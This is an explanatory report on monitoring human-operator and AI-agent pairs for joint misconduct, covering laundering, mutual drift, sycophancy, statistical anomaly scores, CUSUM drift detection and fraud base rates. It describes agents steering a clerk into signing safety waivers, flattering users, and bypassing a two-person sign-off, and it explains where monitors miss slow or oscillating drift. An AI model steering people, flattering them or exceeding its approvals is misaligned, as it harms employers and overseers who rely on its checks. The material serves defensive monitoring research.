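# Detecting joint misconduct by a human operator and an AI agent

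## What joint misconduct is and what records it leaves

Joint misconduct by a human operator and an AI agent is wrongdoing that the two produce together and that may not show in either one's record alone. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to take actions such as sending messages, editing files or making payments. The operator is the person who directs the agent through instructions, settings or approvals, not the company that deploys the model. One operator and one agent form a pair, which research papers also call a dyad. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes how security teams have long compared each employee with a baseline, a record of that employee's normal behaviour. A newer line of work monitors agents, but monitoring the pair is less familiar.

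The established concept nearest to joint misconduct is collusion. *A Taxonomy of Collusion in Information Systems*, by Armbruster, Kannengießer and colleagues, defines it as covert cooperation among people, technical artifacts or both, for unfair advantage or to harm others. The paper adds that people increasingly delegate collusive behaviour to algorithms, sometimes unintentionally. Joint misconduct is broader because it includes cases where the operator and the agent have no agreement, such as when the agent talks the operator into breaking a rule.

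### Laundering, steering and mutual drift

In a hypothetical example, a purchasing clerk at a manufacturer uses an AI agent to vet new suppliers. The agent looks up who owns each company, contacts two trade references, scores the bidders and recommends one. The clerk then approves or rejects the recommendation. Company rules forbid buying from relatives and require two references and a valid safety certificate from every supplier, but they let clerks waive the ownership check on small orders.

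Laundering means getting an agent to carry out misconduct so that the person's own record looks clean or deniable. Suppose the clerk wants a contract to go to her brother-in-law. She never asks the agent to favour him. Instead, she switches off the ownership check for small orders, adds a scoring bonus for nearby firms, and two days later asks for a ranking, which his firm tops. Her record shows a settings change that the rules permit, an ordinary request and an approval of the highest-scoring bidder. The agent's record shows that it followed its configuration. Combined with knowledge of the family tie, the two records show that she changed the settings two days before the only tender the change affected, and that her relative's firm won it. This is a joint anomaly, an unusual combination of individually ordinary entries. It justifies an inquiry but doesn't prove misconduct, since an honest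 clerk in a hurry could leave much the same trail.

Steering is the reverse, where the agent's outputs move the person toward beliefs or acts she would not otherwise have reached. Suppose now that the clerk has no relative in the business. A supplier of lifting gear lacks a safety certificate, and the agent tells her that the certificate is a formality, that most buyers waive it, and that a waiver is attached for her signature. She signs it, and signs eleven more over the spring. Her own record shows that she broke the certificate rule twelve times. The agent's log contains advice and drafts but no approvals. The combined record shows that every waiver followed a message proposing it, and that she signed none for the orders she handled while the agent was offline. Something similar happens in ordinary chatbot use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations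 with Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes users who sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted sending words they felt were not their own.

In mutual drift, the operator and the agent respond to each other's behavior in ways that gradually lead both away from acceptable conduct, without either needing to intend it. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes drift as a gradual, often unnoticed shift from a baseline toward a state that the system would not typically reach on its own. In January the clerk accepts one reference instead of two for an urgent order. The agent saves a note that she prefers quick checks, and in February it offers one reference as standard. Nobody complains, so she stops opening the reports. By June the agent is passing suppliers based on their own websites, she is approving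 them in four seconds, and the company pays a firm that does not exist. Her approval times and the agent's list of checks each change little from month to month, so a monitor that compares either one with its recent past finds little. The combined record shows the approval times and the list of checks getting shorter in turn, and a comparison with January shows how much both have changed.

### Who holds the records

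Reconstructing these episodes takes six kinds of record. Here, "platform" means the company whose software runs the agent and connects it to tools. Who holds each record depends on the contract and the set-up, but the usual arrangement is roughly as follows.

| Record | In the clerk's case | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her requests to the agent | Model provider and platform; the employer too, if its plan includes logs |
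| Standing configuration and memory files | The ownership setting; the note about quick checks | Platform, or the clerk's own computer |
| Tool calls | Registry look-ups, messages to referees | Platform; the systems at the other end keep their side |
| Outputs | Rankings, advice, draft waivers | Model provider and platform |
| Approvals | Her sign-offs, with times | Employer |
| Acts outside the system | A phone call to her brother-in-law | Employer in part; often nobody |

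Configuration and memory deserve more attention than they usually get. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a user sees only the finished answer, which the agent has composed from the model's prior training, retrieved memory, tool results and policy settings. The survey cites a case in which observers mistook poisoned shared memory for a fault in the model. An investigator who read only the June outputs of the clerk's agent could make the same mistake, because the cause is in a note from January.

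Approvals can also mislead. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a sign-off that normally required two people. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, interpret this as the agent using the engineer's standing in the process for decisions the engineer never made.

Organisations rarely join the records, partly for technical reasons. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) notes that they typically log human actions, AI predictions and controller commands separately and seldom align them in time. The clerk's case depends on intervals of days, minutes and seconds, so unsynchronised clocks alone could undermine it. Outsiders have even less information. A referee who receives a strange enquiry from the agent cannot trace it to the clerk, which *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls the problem of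 agent attribution. Privacy protections also keep the records apart, with good reason. Sharma and McCain's team could analyse only single transcripts, and usually could not observe what users did afterwards.

Wang and Zhu's team studied 695 incidents from the two main open repositories of incident reports and found that neither records how autonomously the agent was running, whether a checkpoint existed, or how many actions came between the last human input and the harm.

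### Whether, when and who

A monitor with all the records in hand still faces separate questions: did misconduct occur, when did it begin, and who moved whom?

Misconduct here means a breach of a law, rule or duty that a reasonably careful person in the operator's position would have recognised, whichever party pushed for it. It is an honest error if the agent confuses two companies with similar names and the clerk approves the wrong one after making the required checks. The twelve waivers are misconduct even if most of the blame lies elsewhere. A harmful belief is not misconduct in itself, because holding it breaks no rule. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied chat logs from 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots, many of them convinced that the chatbot was sentient. The logs are useful evidence of how a person and a machine influence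 each other, but they cannot show how often that influence leads to misconduct.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives the most exact definition of when misconduct starts and ends. Its "harm window" opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when the agent executes the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be too early to be justified, and one at message 71 would be too late to help. The paper defines the window by what the agent does because only the agent's actions can carry out the goal. For laundering, this means the window opens late, since the clerk changed the settings before the agent did anything. The definition fits mutual drift even less well, because there may be no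 message at which anyone commits to anything. The starting date then depends on a judgement about how far behaviour can move from where it was in January before it counts as misconduct.

Attribution means deciding how far each party caused, or is responsible for, what the pair did. Mehta and Moore's group separate four pathways of influence: chatbot to person, person to chatbot, and each party's influence on its own later messages. They test whether one party's past messages improve predictions of the other's next ones. This test establishes order in time, which is necessary for causation but not enough to prove it. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives a similar warning about software that traces an agent's action back to its sources: the chains it recovers describe evidence in the visible history, but do not establish a mechanism inside the model or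 assign responsibility to individuals. Counterfactual replay, which reruns an episode with one party replaced, comes closer to a causal test. An investigator could rerun the tender with the ownership check on, or give the spring's suppliers to a different agent. Replacing the clerk is harder, because nobody can restore her to the state she was in last March.

Incident catalogues tend to force a choice between the human and the agent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sorts 487 records into mutually exclusive causal roles: the agent acted (380), the AI system was the target (69), a human acted on its output (36), or testers merely elicited a behaviour (2). None of these roles describes a human and an agent acting together. The registry marks 113 records as debatable on this point.

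### Sycophancy

A clerk's shortcut is more likely to become a habit if her agent tends to agree with her. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment is called sycophancy. It makes laundering easier and drift faster, and a sycophantic agent can steer a person just by confirming a bad idea.

Training on human approval is part of the cause. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this increases agreement with false beliefs. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum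 to one. Agreement therefore rises exactly when the average weight e^(βr) is larger for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Suppose the model originally agrees 20% of the time that one reference is plenty, and every agreeing answer has a reward one point higher than every correction. With β at 1, the rate rises to about 40%. If the model had almost never agreed originally, the same training would leave the rate low.

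*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. A case in a deployed model followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, by the company's account, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI said the changes weakened its primary reward signal, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

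Newer evidence suggests that approval training does not fully explain unwarranted agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from warranted agreement. In three datasets of human preferences, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than the reverse, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. Approval training may still contribute, because optimisation can magnify a small bias. They also found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. A memory file about the clerk's preferences is this kind of profile.

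### Measures of detection

Suppose an employer monitors 1,000 pairs, of which 20 are engaged in misconduct. The monitor flags 65 pairs, 16 of them guilty and 49 innocent.

- False positive rate is the share of innocent pairs that the monitor flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are guilty: 16 of 65, or about 25%.
- Recall is the share of guilty pairs that the monitor flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
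- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low: here about 0.38.
- AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random guilty pair gets a higher suspicion score than a random innocent one: 0.5 is guessing, and 0.9 means the guilty pair scores higher nine times in ten.

At a 5% false positive rate, three of every four accusations here are wrong, because misconduct is so rare that even a small error rate among the innocent produces more false accusations than correct ones. F1 obscures this problem when a test set contains too high a share of guilty examples. On 500 guilty and 500 innocent pairs, the same monitor's F1 rises to 0.86, although it is no better at telling them apart. Pramod and colleagues therefore omit F1 and report recall with the false positive rate held below 10%.

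The labels behind such scores are uncertain. Mehta and colleagues had a language model mark the user messages that endorsed a delusion. It reached a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80 against the majority view of three human raters, who agreed with one another only moderately.

### The missing dataset

No public dataset of real human-agent misconduct appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had opted into public logging. It includes the prompts, the agents' responses and about 2 million tool calls. Its annotations cover success, intent and pushback, but not misconduct, and people who are defrauding their employer are unlikely to opt in. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines part of this collection with other logs, for a total of 20,574 sessions,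 and studies misalignment between developer and agent, which mostly means agents doing the job badly. WildChat, the source for *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), has about a million conversation transcripts, but they contain no agent actions.

Larger records exist but are privately held. *AgentLogs* (2026) notes that Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million production conversations and released only aggregates. One reason for caution, given in *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of human-agent work, is that screen recordings and interaction logs may contain sensitive information.

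Researchers who need labelled examples of wrongdoing therefore create them. Pramod's benchmark has about 6,200 traces, in which a language model wrote the agent's side and, for harmful tasks that were split into parts, also simulated the tool results. Zuniga and colleagues inserted faults into 1,918 recordings of household tasks, so they know exactly who caused each fault and when, but they acknowledge that these faults are cleaner than the mixed, gradual deviations that occur in practice. Much of the other evidence on joint misconduct comes from price-fixing between people, laboratory cheating games and the chat logs of people in distress. Each source covers some part of what a human and an agent do together, but none was designed to detect their joint misconduct.

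## Why a pair can look abnormal when neither party does

Security software usually learns separate baselines of normal behavior for people and for machines. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a design in which the warning signs for a person include a new device, a newly opened dataset, or work at an hour when that person is almost never active. For a non-human identity, such as an automated service, they include a new network destination or an abnormal volume of calls. Each baseline is a marginal distribution, which describes how often one party does each thing regardless of what the other does. A joint distribution describes how often each combination of their acts occurs. It can't be worked out from the two marginal distributions alone, so a pair can look abnormal while each party looks ordinary.

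### A score for unexpected combinations

Suppose a clerk marks 10% of her requests urgent, an agent skips a supplier check on 10% of requests, and both rates are normal for the company. If the two acts were independent, both would occur on 1% of requests, or 2 in 200. In one such pair, both occur on 16 in 200. The table gives that pair's counts, with the numbers expected under independence in brackets.

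| | Check done | Check skipped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked urgent | 4 (18) | 16 (2) | 20 |
| Not marked urgent | 176 (162) | 4 (18) | 180 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The totals are exactly what the company expects, so a monitor limited to them would find nothing.

A standard measure of the discrepancy is log₂[p(h,a) / (p(h)p(a))], where h is the human's act, a is the agent's act, p(h,a) is how often the two acts occur together, and p(h) and p(a) are how often each occurs overall. The score is zero when the acts are independent. For this pair, the ratio is 0.08 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 8, so the score is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

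*Beauty and Brains* (Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes, 2015) uses the same quantity with the sign reversed to find combinations that are rarer than expected. In its example, about half of a population drinks Coke and about half drinks Pepsi, but almost nobody drinks both, so a person who does is an anomaly even though each habit is common. In monitoring, a high positive score with the original sign identifies a pair whose acts coincide too often. The reversed score can identify a single odd episode, such as a four-second approval of a report full of warnings, in a company where quick approvals and warnings are both common but rarely occur together.

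The score does not reflect how much data it is based on. Under independence, the chance of 16 or more coincidences in 200 requests is about 3 in 10 billion. That figure takes the company's 10% rates as given. Fixing this pair's own totals at 20 and 20, as Fisher's exact test does, lowers it to about 1 in 8 quadrillion. A pair with 2 coincidences in 25 requests also scores 3 bits, but the chance of at least that many under independence is 2.6%. Among 10,000 innocent pairs, the expected number with at least 16 coincidences in 200 requests is 0.000003, compared with about 258 with at least 2 in 25.

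Conventional thresholds are too loose for monitoring on this scale. *Multi-Aspect Mining and Anomaly Detection for Heterogeneous Tensor Streams* (2026), which looks for group anomalies in streams of data, flags anything with a probability below 0.05 of occurring by chance. Testing one combination of acts in each of 10,000 innocent pairs with that rule would produce about 500 false alarms. Bertens and colleagues suggest a threshold three standard deviations above the mean score, which guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 10% whatever the distribution, but that still allows up to 1,000 false alarms among the same 10,000 pairs.

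A monitor will probably also test many combinations of acts. With 50 kinds of human act and 50 kinds of agent act, there are 2,500 combinations per pair, or 25 million tests across the company. To keep the expected number of false alarms at 0.05, each test needs a threshold of 0.05 divided by 25 million, or 2 in a billion (a Bonferroni correction). A monitor using this threshold would still flag the pair with 16 coincidences.

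### Why dependence is usually innocent

Chance was easy to rule out in this example, but it was never the most likely innocent explanation. The calculation compares the pair with two parties who act independently, whereas a useful agent responds to its user. If the clerk marks a request urgent and the company's rules allow a faster procedure for urgent requests, the agent should use that procedure.

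Real urgency could also cause both acts without either party influencing the other. Suppose 10% of requests have a genuine deadline. On those, the clerk marks the request urgent 90% of the time, and the agent, applying its own rules to the delivery date, skips the check 90% of the time. On all other requests, each act occurs about 1.1% of the time. Both overall rates are still 10%, but the expected number of coincidences in 200 requests is 200 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 16.2, which accounts for the whole anomaly.

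Statisticians call a common cause of this kind a confounder, and ignoring one can have serious consequences. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes the 1988 trial of Jane Bolding, an American nurse accused of murdering patients. She had been the primary nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the probability of this by chance was about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the state had at most placed her at the scene. The testimony dealt only with chance, and the report points out that unmeasured changes in a hospital's circumstances can also raise the death rate during one person's shifts.

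The remedy is a better standard of comparison than independence. Conditioning on the task, t, gives log₂[p(h,a|t) / (p(h|t)p(a|t))], which means calculating the score separately for requests of the same kind. In the deadline example this comes out at zero. It removes common causes that the task record captures, but it leaves in the agent's legitimate response to the clerk. Comparing the pair with similar pairs on similar tasks removes that too:

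log₂[p_pair(h,a|t) / p_peers(h,a|t)]

Since p(h,a|t) equals p(h|t) × p(a|h,t), this excess is the sum of two parts:

log₂[p_pair(h|t) / p_peers(h|t)] + log₂[p_pair(a|h,t) / p_peers(a|h,t)]

Suppose other clerks mark 4% of routine requests urgent, and their agents skip the check on a quarter of those, so the combination occurs on 1% of routine requests. This clerk marks 8% urgent and her agent skips the check on all of them, so the combination occurs on 8%. The excess is again 3 bits: 1 bit because she marks twice as many routine requests urgent as other clerks, and 2 bits because her agent is four times as likely to skip the check on those requests. This split does not establish who is to blame, since she may have configured the agent to behave that way. In steering, where the agent acts first, the split should use p(a|t) first and then p(h|a,t).

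The task description t has to come from a record that neither party controls, such as the delivery date in the ordering system. If the monitor used the clerk's own "urgent" label instead, it would treat her false labels as a legitimate reason for skipping checks.

Comparing a pair with its peers can also fail. If every pair in the company uses the same model and an update makes that model more sycophantic, all the pairs change together and none stands out. Comparing each pair with its own past behavior would show the change but would not detect a pair that was dishonest from its first day, so a monitor needs both comparisons.

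Hospital statisticians have a similar problem, because a surgeon who takes sicker patients will lose more of them. They adjust for each patient's risk, but Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on cardiac surgery data and found that the number of false alarms depended considerably on the mix of patients. Similarly, a clerk who moves to a different product line could change her monitor's false alarm rate without changing her conduct. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a study of alerts sent to English hospitals, estimates that random variation alone could have triggered one in five of them even after adjustment for case mix.

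### Comparing whole patterns of behaviour

The score depends on someone choosing which acts to tabulate, whereas group anomaly detection compares groups on their whole pattern of behaviour. *A Survey on Social Media Anomaly Detection* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2016) describes a point anomaly as one abnormal individual and a group anomaly as an unusual pattern across several people whose separate activities may appear normal. Its examples include insiders who coordinate and users who collude on false product reviews.

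One influential method is the one-class support measure machine, which Muandet and Schölkopf (2013), in *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Treat each group as a sample from a probability distribution over behaviours, so that comparisons involve the spread and the correlations as well as the average.
2. Choose a kernel, a function k(x,y) that measures how similar two data points are. The similarity of two groups is the average of k over every pairing of a point from one group with a point from the other.
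3. Use these similarities to place each group at a single position in an abstract space. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, two different distributions never share a position, so this step loses no information.
4. Find the flat boundary that best separates the groups from the origin of that space, allowing some groups to fall on the wrong side. A setting called ν caps the fraction that may do so.
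5. Flag the groups on the wrong side as anomalous.

In one test, each group was a cloud of points. The 20 normal groups had the same tilt, and two anomalous groups were rotated by 60 degrees. The new method found the rotated groups. An older method, which used only each group's average, could detect groups far from the rest but missed the rotated ones. In another test, the researchers added 50 false clusters, assembled at random from ordinary galaxies, to 505 galaxy clusters of about 10 to 15 galaxies each. Comparing averages again failed to detect the false clusters.

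It is better to treat each request as a data point than each member of the human-agent pair, because two points are hardly enough to estimate a distribution. Each request has coordinates for the clerk's act, the agent's act and the task. Two hundred requests then form a group of 200, and its distribution is the joint distribution the monitor needs. However, the method assumes that the points are independent draws and ignores their order, which is much of the evidence in mutual drift.

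Another family of methods describes a group by its mix of roles. *GLAD* (Yu, He and Liu, 2014) assigns each person a group and a role, and each role has a typical pattern of activity. All groups draw on the same roles, but in different proportions. The model infers groups and roles together from what people do and who communicates with whom, then scores each group by how improbable its members' roles would be under the normal proportions. A team whose members all have ordinary roles can therefore be anomalous because too many of them have the same one.

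Anomalous groups are harder to detect when they have fewer members. Yu and colleagues tested detection on a simulated network of 500 people, in which normal groups had two roles in proportions of 10% and 90% and anomalous groups had the reverse. Accuracy fell as they divided the 500 people into more groups, up to 50, because each group had fewer members to learn from. Groups of two would be harder still. In a normal group of ten, the chance that nine or more members have the rarer role is about 1 in 100 million. In a normal group of two, the chance that both have it is 1 in 100.

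Later work has mostly focused on describing groups in more detail and on finding groups that nobody has listed in advance. *Group Anomaly Detection using Deep Generative Models* (Chalapathy, Toth and Chawla, 2018) used neural networks that learn to reproduce normal groups, but the user still had to supply the group memberships. *Graph Anomaly Detection at Group Level* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) instead builds candidate groups around suspicious nodes in a network. *Clustering-Based Collective Anomaly Detection in IoT Systems* (2026) also works without preset groups, combining a graph neural network with clustering. Finding unlisted groups is useful for detecting fraud rings, but an employer generally knows which clerk uses which agent. It would matter more if one clerk ran several agents or several clerks shared one.

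Small groups have had less attention. The method in *SetAD* (2025) scores sets of data points together and performed better on larger sets, which is discouraging for a pair with a short history. Hazard, Resnick and colleagues (2026) offer a more directly useful idea in *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information*, a paper from the software company Howso. They consider a merchant whose fraudulent invoices each look normal. If all the invoices are slightly odd, adding up how surprising each one is will expose the merchant. If they are all thoroughly typical, that sum will be low, and an investigator has to check whether the invoices vary as much as genuine ones do. This second check might catch a clerk and an agent who keep every order just below an approval limit.

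### Detecting slow drift

None of these scores says when a pair's behaviour changed. A standard tool for that is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. *Fundamental Limits Of Quickest Change-point Detection With Continuous-Variable Quantum States* (2025) describes it as particularly sensitive to small but persistent shifts, since it accumulates evidence over the whole history. In the form used in *Outbreak detection and evaluation of a school-based influenza-like-illness syndromic surveillance in Tianjin*, the calculation is:

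S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (x_t − μ₀)/σ − k)

Here x_t is this week's count, μ₀ and σ are the baseline mean and standard deviation, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, h.

Suppose that in a busy pair the clerk marks a routine request urgent and the agent skips the check about 20 times a week, with a standard deviation of 4. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, eight weeks might go like this:

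| Week | Count | Standard deviations above baseline | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 23 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 26 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 27 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 26 | 1.50 | 4.75 |

No single week is two standard deviations above the baseline, so a test that checks each week separately would not raise an alarm, but CUSUM raises one in week 8.

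*Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) explains why the formula subtracts k and resets the sum to zero. Subtracting k makes the sum tend to fall in normal times. Otherwise, it would eventually cross the threshold by chance. Without the reset, a long quiet period would leave the sum deeply negative, and it would have to climb back before it could register a change. Years of good conduct by a pair could therefore delay the detection of later misconduct.

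CUSUM is close to the best available method for detecting an abrupt change between two known distributions. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026) cites Lorden's 1971 proof that, as false alarms become very rare, no other procedure with the same false alarm rate has an appreciably shorter worst-case delay. The proof doesn't cover mutual drift, which is gradual and not known in advance. *Trivium* (2026) states that the expected delay is inversely proportional to how far the new behaviour is from the old, and that CUSUM does not solve the problem of arbitrary drift.

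Monitoring more pairs also lengthens the delay. If weekly counts are independent and normally distributed, the settings above produce a false alarm about once in 340 weeks for each innocent pair, or about 30 a week across 10,000 pairs. Raising h from 4 to about 11.3 reduces that to roughly one a year for the whole company, but increases the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from about 8 weeks to 23.

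An alarm also does not show what caused it. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied the method to birth records and confirmed a period with 27 newborns in poor condition in a year, ten more than expected. The paper recommends checking the accuracy of the data before investigating anything else. For a pair, that would mean finding out whether the agent's software had started logging skipped checks differently.

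### Baselines that absorb the drift

CUSUM detected the change in the table because the baseline stayed fixed. Many systems update their baselines continually so that seasonal changes and new duties do not set off alarms. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes a widely used family of disease-surveillance methods, one of which compares each count with the mean of the previous seven counts.

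Suppose the number of skipped checks rises steadily by a tenth of a standard deviation each week. Each week's count is then 0.4 standard deviations above the mean of the previous seven weeks, which are on average four weeks old. That is less than the allowance of 0.5, so CUSUM tends not to accumulate anything. After a year the pair's count has risen 5.2 standard deviations, but the drift alone would not have triggered an alarm. Against a fixed January baseline, the difference would have reached 3 standard deviations in week 30.

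Simulations show the same effect. *Modeling emergency department visit patterns for infectious disease complaints* added artificial outbreaks to hospital data and found that using recent errors to correct the forecast did not improve detection, because the corrected forecast tended to underestimate outbreaks that lasted several days.

A common precaution is to leave a gap between the baseline and the period under test. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* describes a two-day gap, called a guard band, and *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* used ten days. In the example, a two-week gap widens the difference from 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. That is just above the allowance, so the CUSUM would rise by only 0.1 a week and take about 40 weeks to reach the threshold. A ten-week gap widens the difference to 1.4, which would trigger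 an alarm much sooner. The veterinary system also removed suspected outbreaks from its baseline, but this protects only against changes large enough for the system to detect.

A permanently fixed baseline also causes problems, because conditions change. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* explains that, during the COVID-19 epidemic, England's alert system used a window from 15 to 56 days earlier, partly to avoid having to account for longer-term changes in testing policy. An AI agent also changes whenever its provider updates the model. An employer could use a recent baseline to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect slow drift, and replace the fixed one only after someone has reviewed how far the pair's behaviour has drifted. Replacing it automatically at each model update would make any earlier drift part of the new baseline.

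A monitor with a fixed baseline can still miss some kinds of drift. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots and monitored the errors of a model that predicted each robot's next reading. As the drift rate increased, the detectors went abruptly from almost never flagging the drift to almost always flagging it. None of them flagged drift that swung back and forth around zero, however large the swings, which Hong attributes to deviations cancelling over each cycle. At one drift rate, a one-legged robot fell about 25 steps after the corruption began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Robots are a distant analogy for office work, but both problems could arise there. A clerk and an agent who relaxed the checks before each quarter's end and tightened them afterwards could escape a monitor that used quarterly averages.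 A single fraudulent payment can also leave the company before any running total of deviations reaches its alarm threshold.

### When misconduct is rare

With 20 guilty pairs in 1,000 and a 5% false positive rate, three of every four accusations were wrong, and fewer than 2% of pairs may well be guilty in practice. *A Survey of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that anomalies often make up less than 1% of insider-threat datasets. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 pairs engage in misconduct, and that a monitor catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 8 guilty pairs and about 100 innocent ones, so about 7% of its accusations are correct. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.08% for half of its accusations to be correct. Repeated testing also increases the number of innocent pairs accused. If the monitor runs monthly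 and its errors are independent from month to month, about 11% of innocent pairs, or more than 1,100, will face at least one false accusation in a year.

The pairs with the highest false positive rates may not produce the most false alarms. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* compared methods on 959 diseases and found that the rarest diseases, with baseline counts of one to four, had very low false positive rates but still produced more false alarms than any other group because there were so many of them. If most clerks use their agents only occasionally, an employer might likewise get more false alarms from those pairs than from any other group.

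Systems built to detect human insiders already produce many false alarms. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports simulations of one such system. A version that correlated events across logs produced 33.7 confirmed false positives per run. Adding evidence about intent and communications let it catch every malicious insider but also increased the number of alerts. The paper leaves colluding insiders to future work.

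The same arithmetic applies to the pair with 16 coincidences. The figure of 3 in 10 billion is the probability of such a record arising by chance, not the probability that the clerk is innocent. Suppose that 1 pair in 1,000 is laundering in this way, that 1 in 50 handles orders where genuine deadlines drive both acts, and that both situations produce such a record equally often. There are then 20 innocent pairs with this record for every guilty one, so the probability of guilt is about 5%. This calculation does not use the 3 in 10 billion, because coincidence is not a serious explanation for either group's record. Green and colleagues stress the same comparison in medical cases, where there are perhaps a dozen proven murders by staff a year among many millions of professionals worldwide.

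A second test can help greatly if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it also caught 80% of the guilty and flagged 1% of the innocent, it would reduce the 8 guilty and 100 innocent pairs to about 6 guilty and 1 innocent. But two tests on the same logs are unlikely to have unrelated errors, because a rush of genuine deadlines could trigger both. The second test should use evidence that a deadline could not have produced, such as a company register that lists the clerk's brother-in-law as the owner of the winning firm.

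## What is known from collusion between people

Investigators often find evidence outside the logs, such as a register entry that names the clerk's brother-in-law, because someone tells them where to look. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys frauds that people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Automated monitoring of transactions or data exposed 3%, and confessions 1%.

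### Frauds with more than one perpetrator

Nearly half of the cases had two or more perpetrators, and those cases cost much more.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Groups did not escape detection for longer than lone fraudsters, but they took money faster. ACFE suggests this is partly because people working together can get around controls. The type of fraud may also matter, since a bribe needs both a payer and a recipient. The most common accomplices were other employees (48%) and vendors (29%).

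These figures do not show how much fraud is collusive. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and the case counted only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. Asking for the largest case probably raises the share with several perpetrators, because those frauds are bigger, but counting only solved cases probably lowers it if accomplices help each other hide. The detection figures cover all frauds, so tips may be more or less important in collusive ones. The 3% for automated monitoring does not measure how well it works, since only about half of the victims had proactive data monitoring.

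Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. This is a concern for monitoring human-agent pairs, because when a clerk uses an agent for work that once required a colleague, one fewer person could report her. Outsiders can still notice signs of misconduct, such as a supplier that loses three tenders in a row to the same small firm and may complain, whether a person or an agent ranked the bids.

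### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a transaction so that no one person controls every stage. In purchasing, one employee might choose the supplier, another approve the payment and a third check the accounts. The stricter two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a single act, such as releasing a large payment. Both controls force a dishonest employee to recruit help, and anyone she approaches might refuse or report her.

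The strength of two-person approval depends on the two people deciding independently. Suppose 1 in 100 employees would knowingly approve a false invoice. If two approvers are chosen at random, the chance that both would do so is 1 in 10,000. More generally, the chance is p × q, where p is the chance that the first approver is dishonest and q is the chance that the second goes along with a dishonest first approver. If a dishonest clerk can choose her own accomplice, q rises close to 1. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100 again, so the second signature adds almost no protection.

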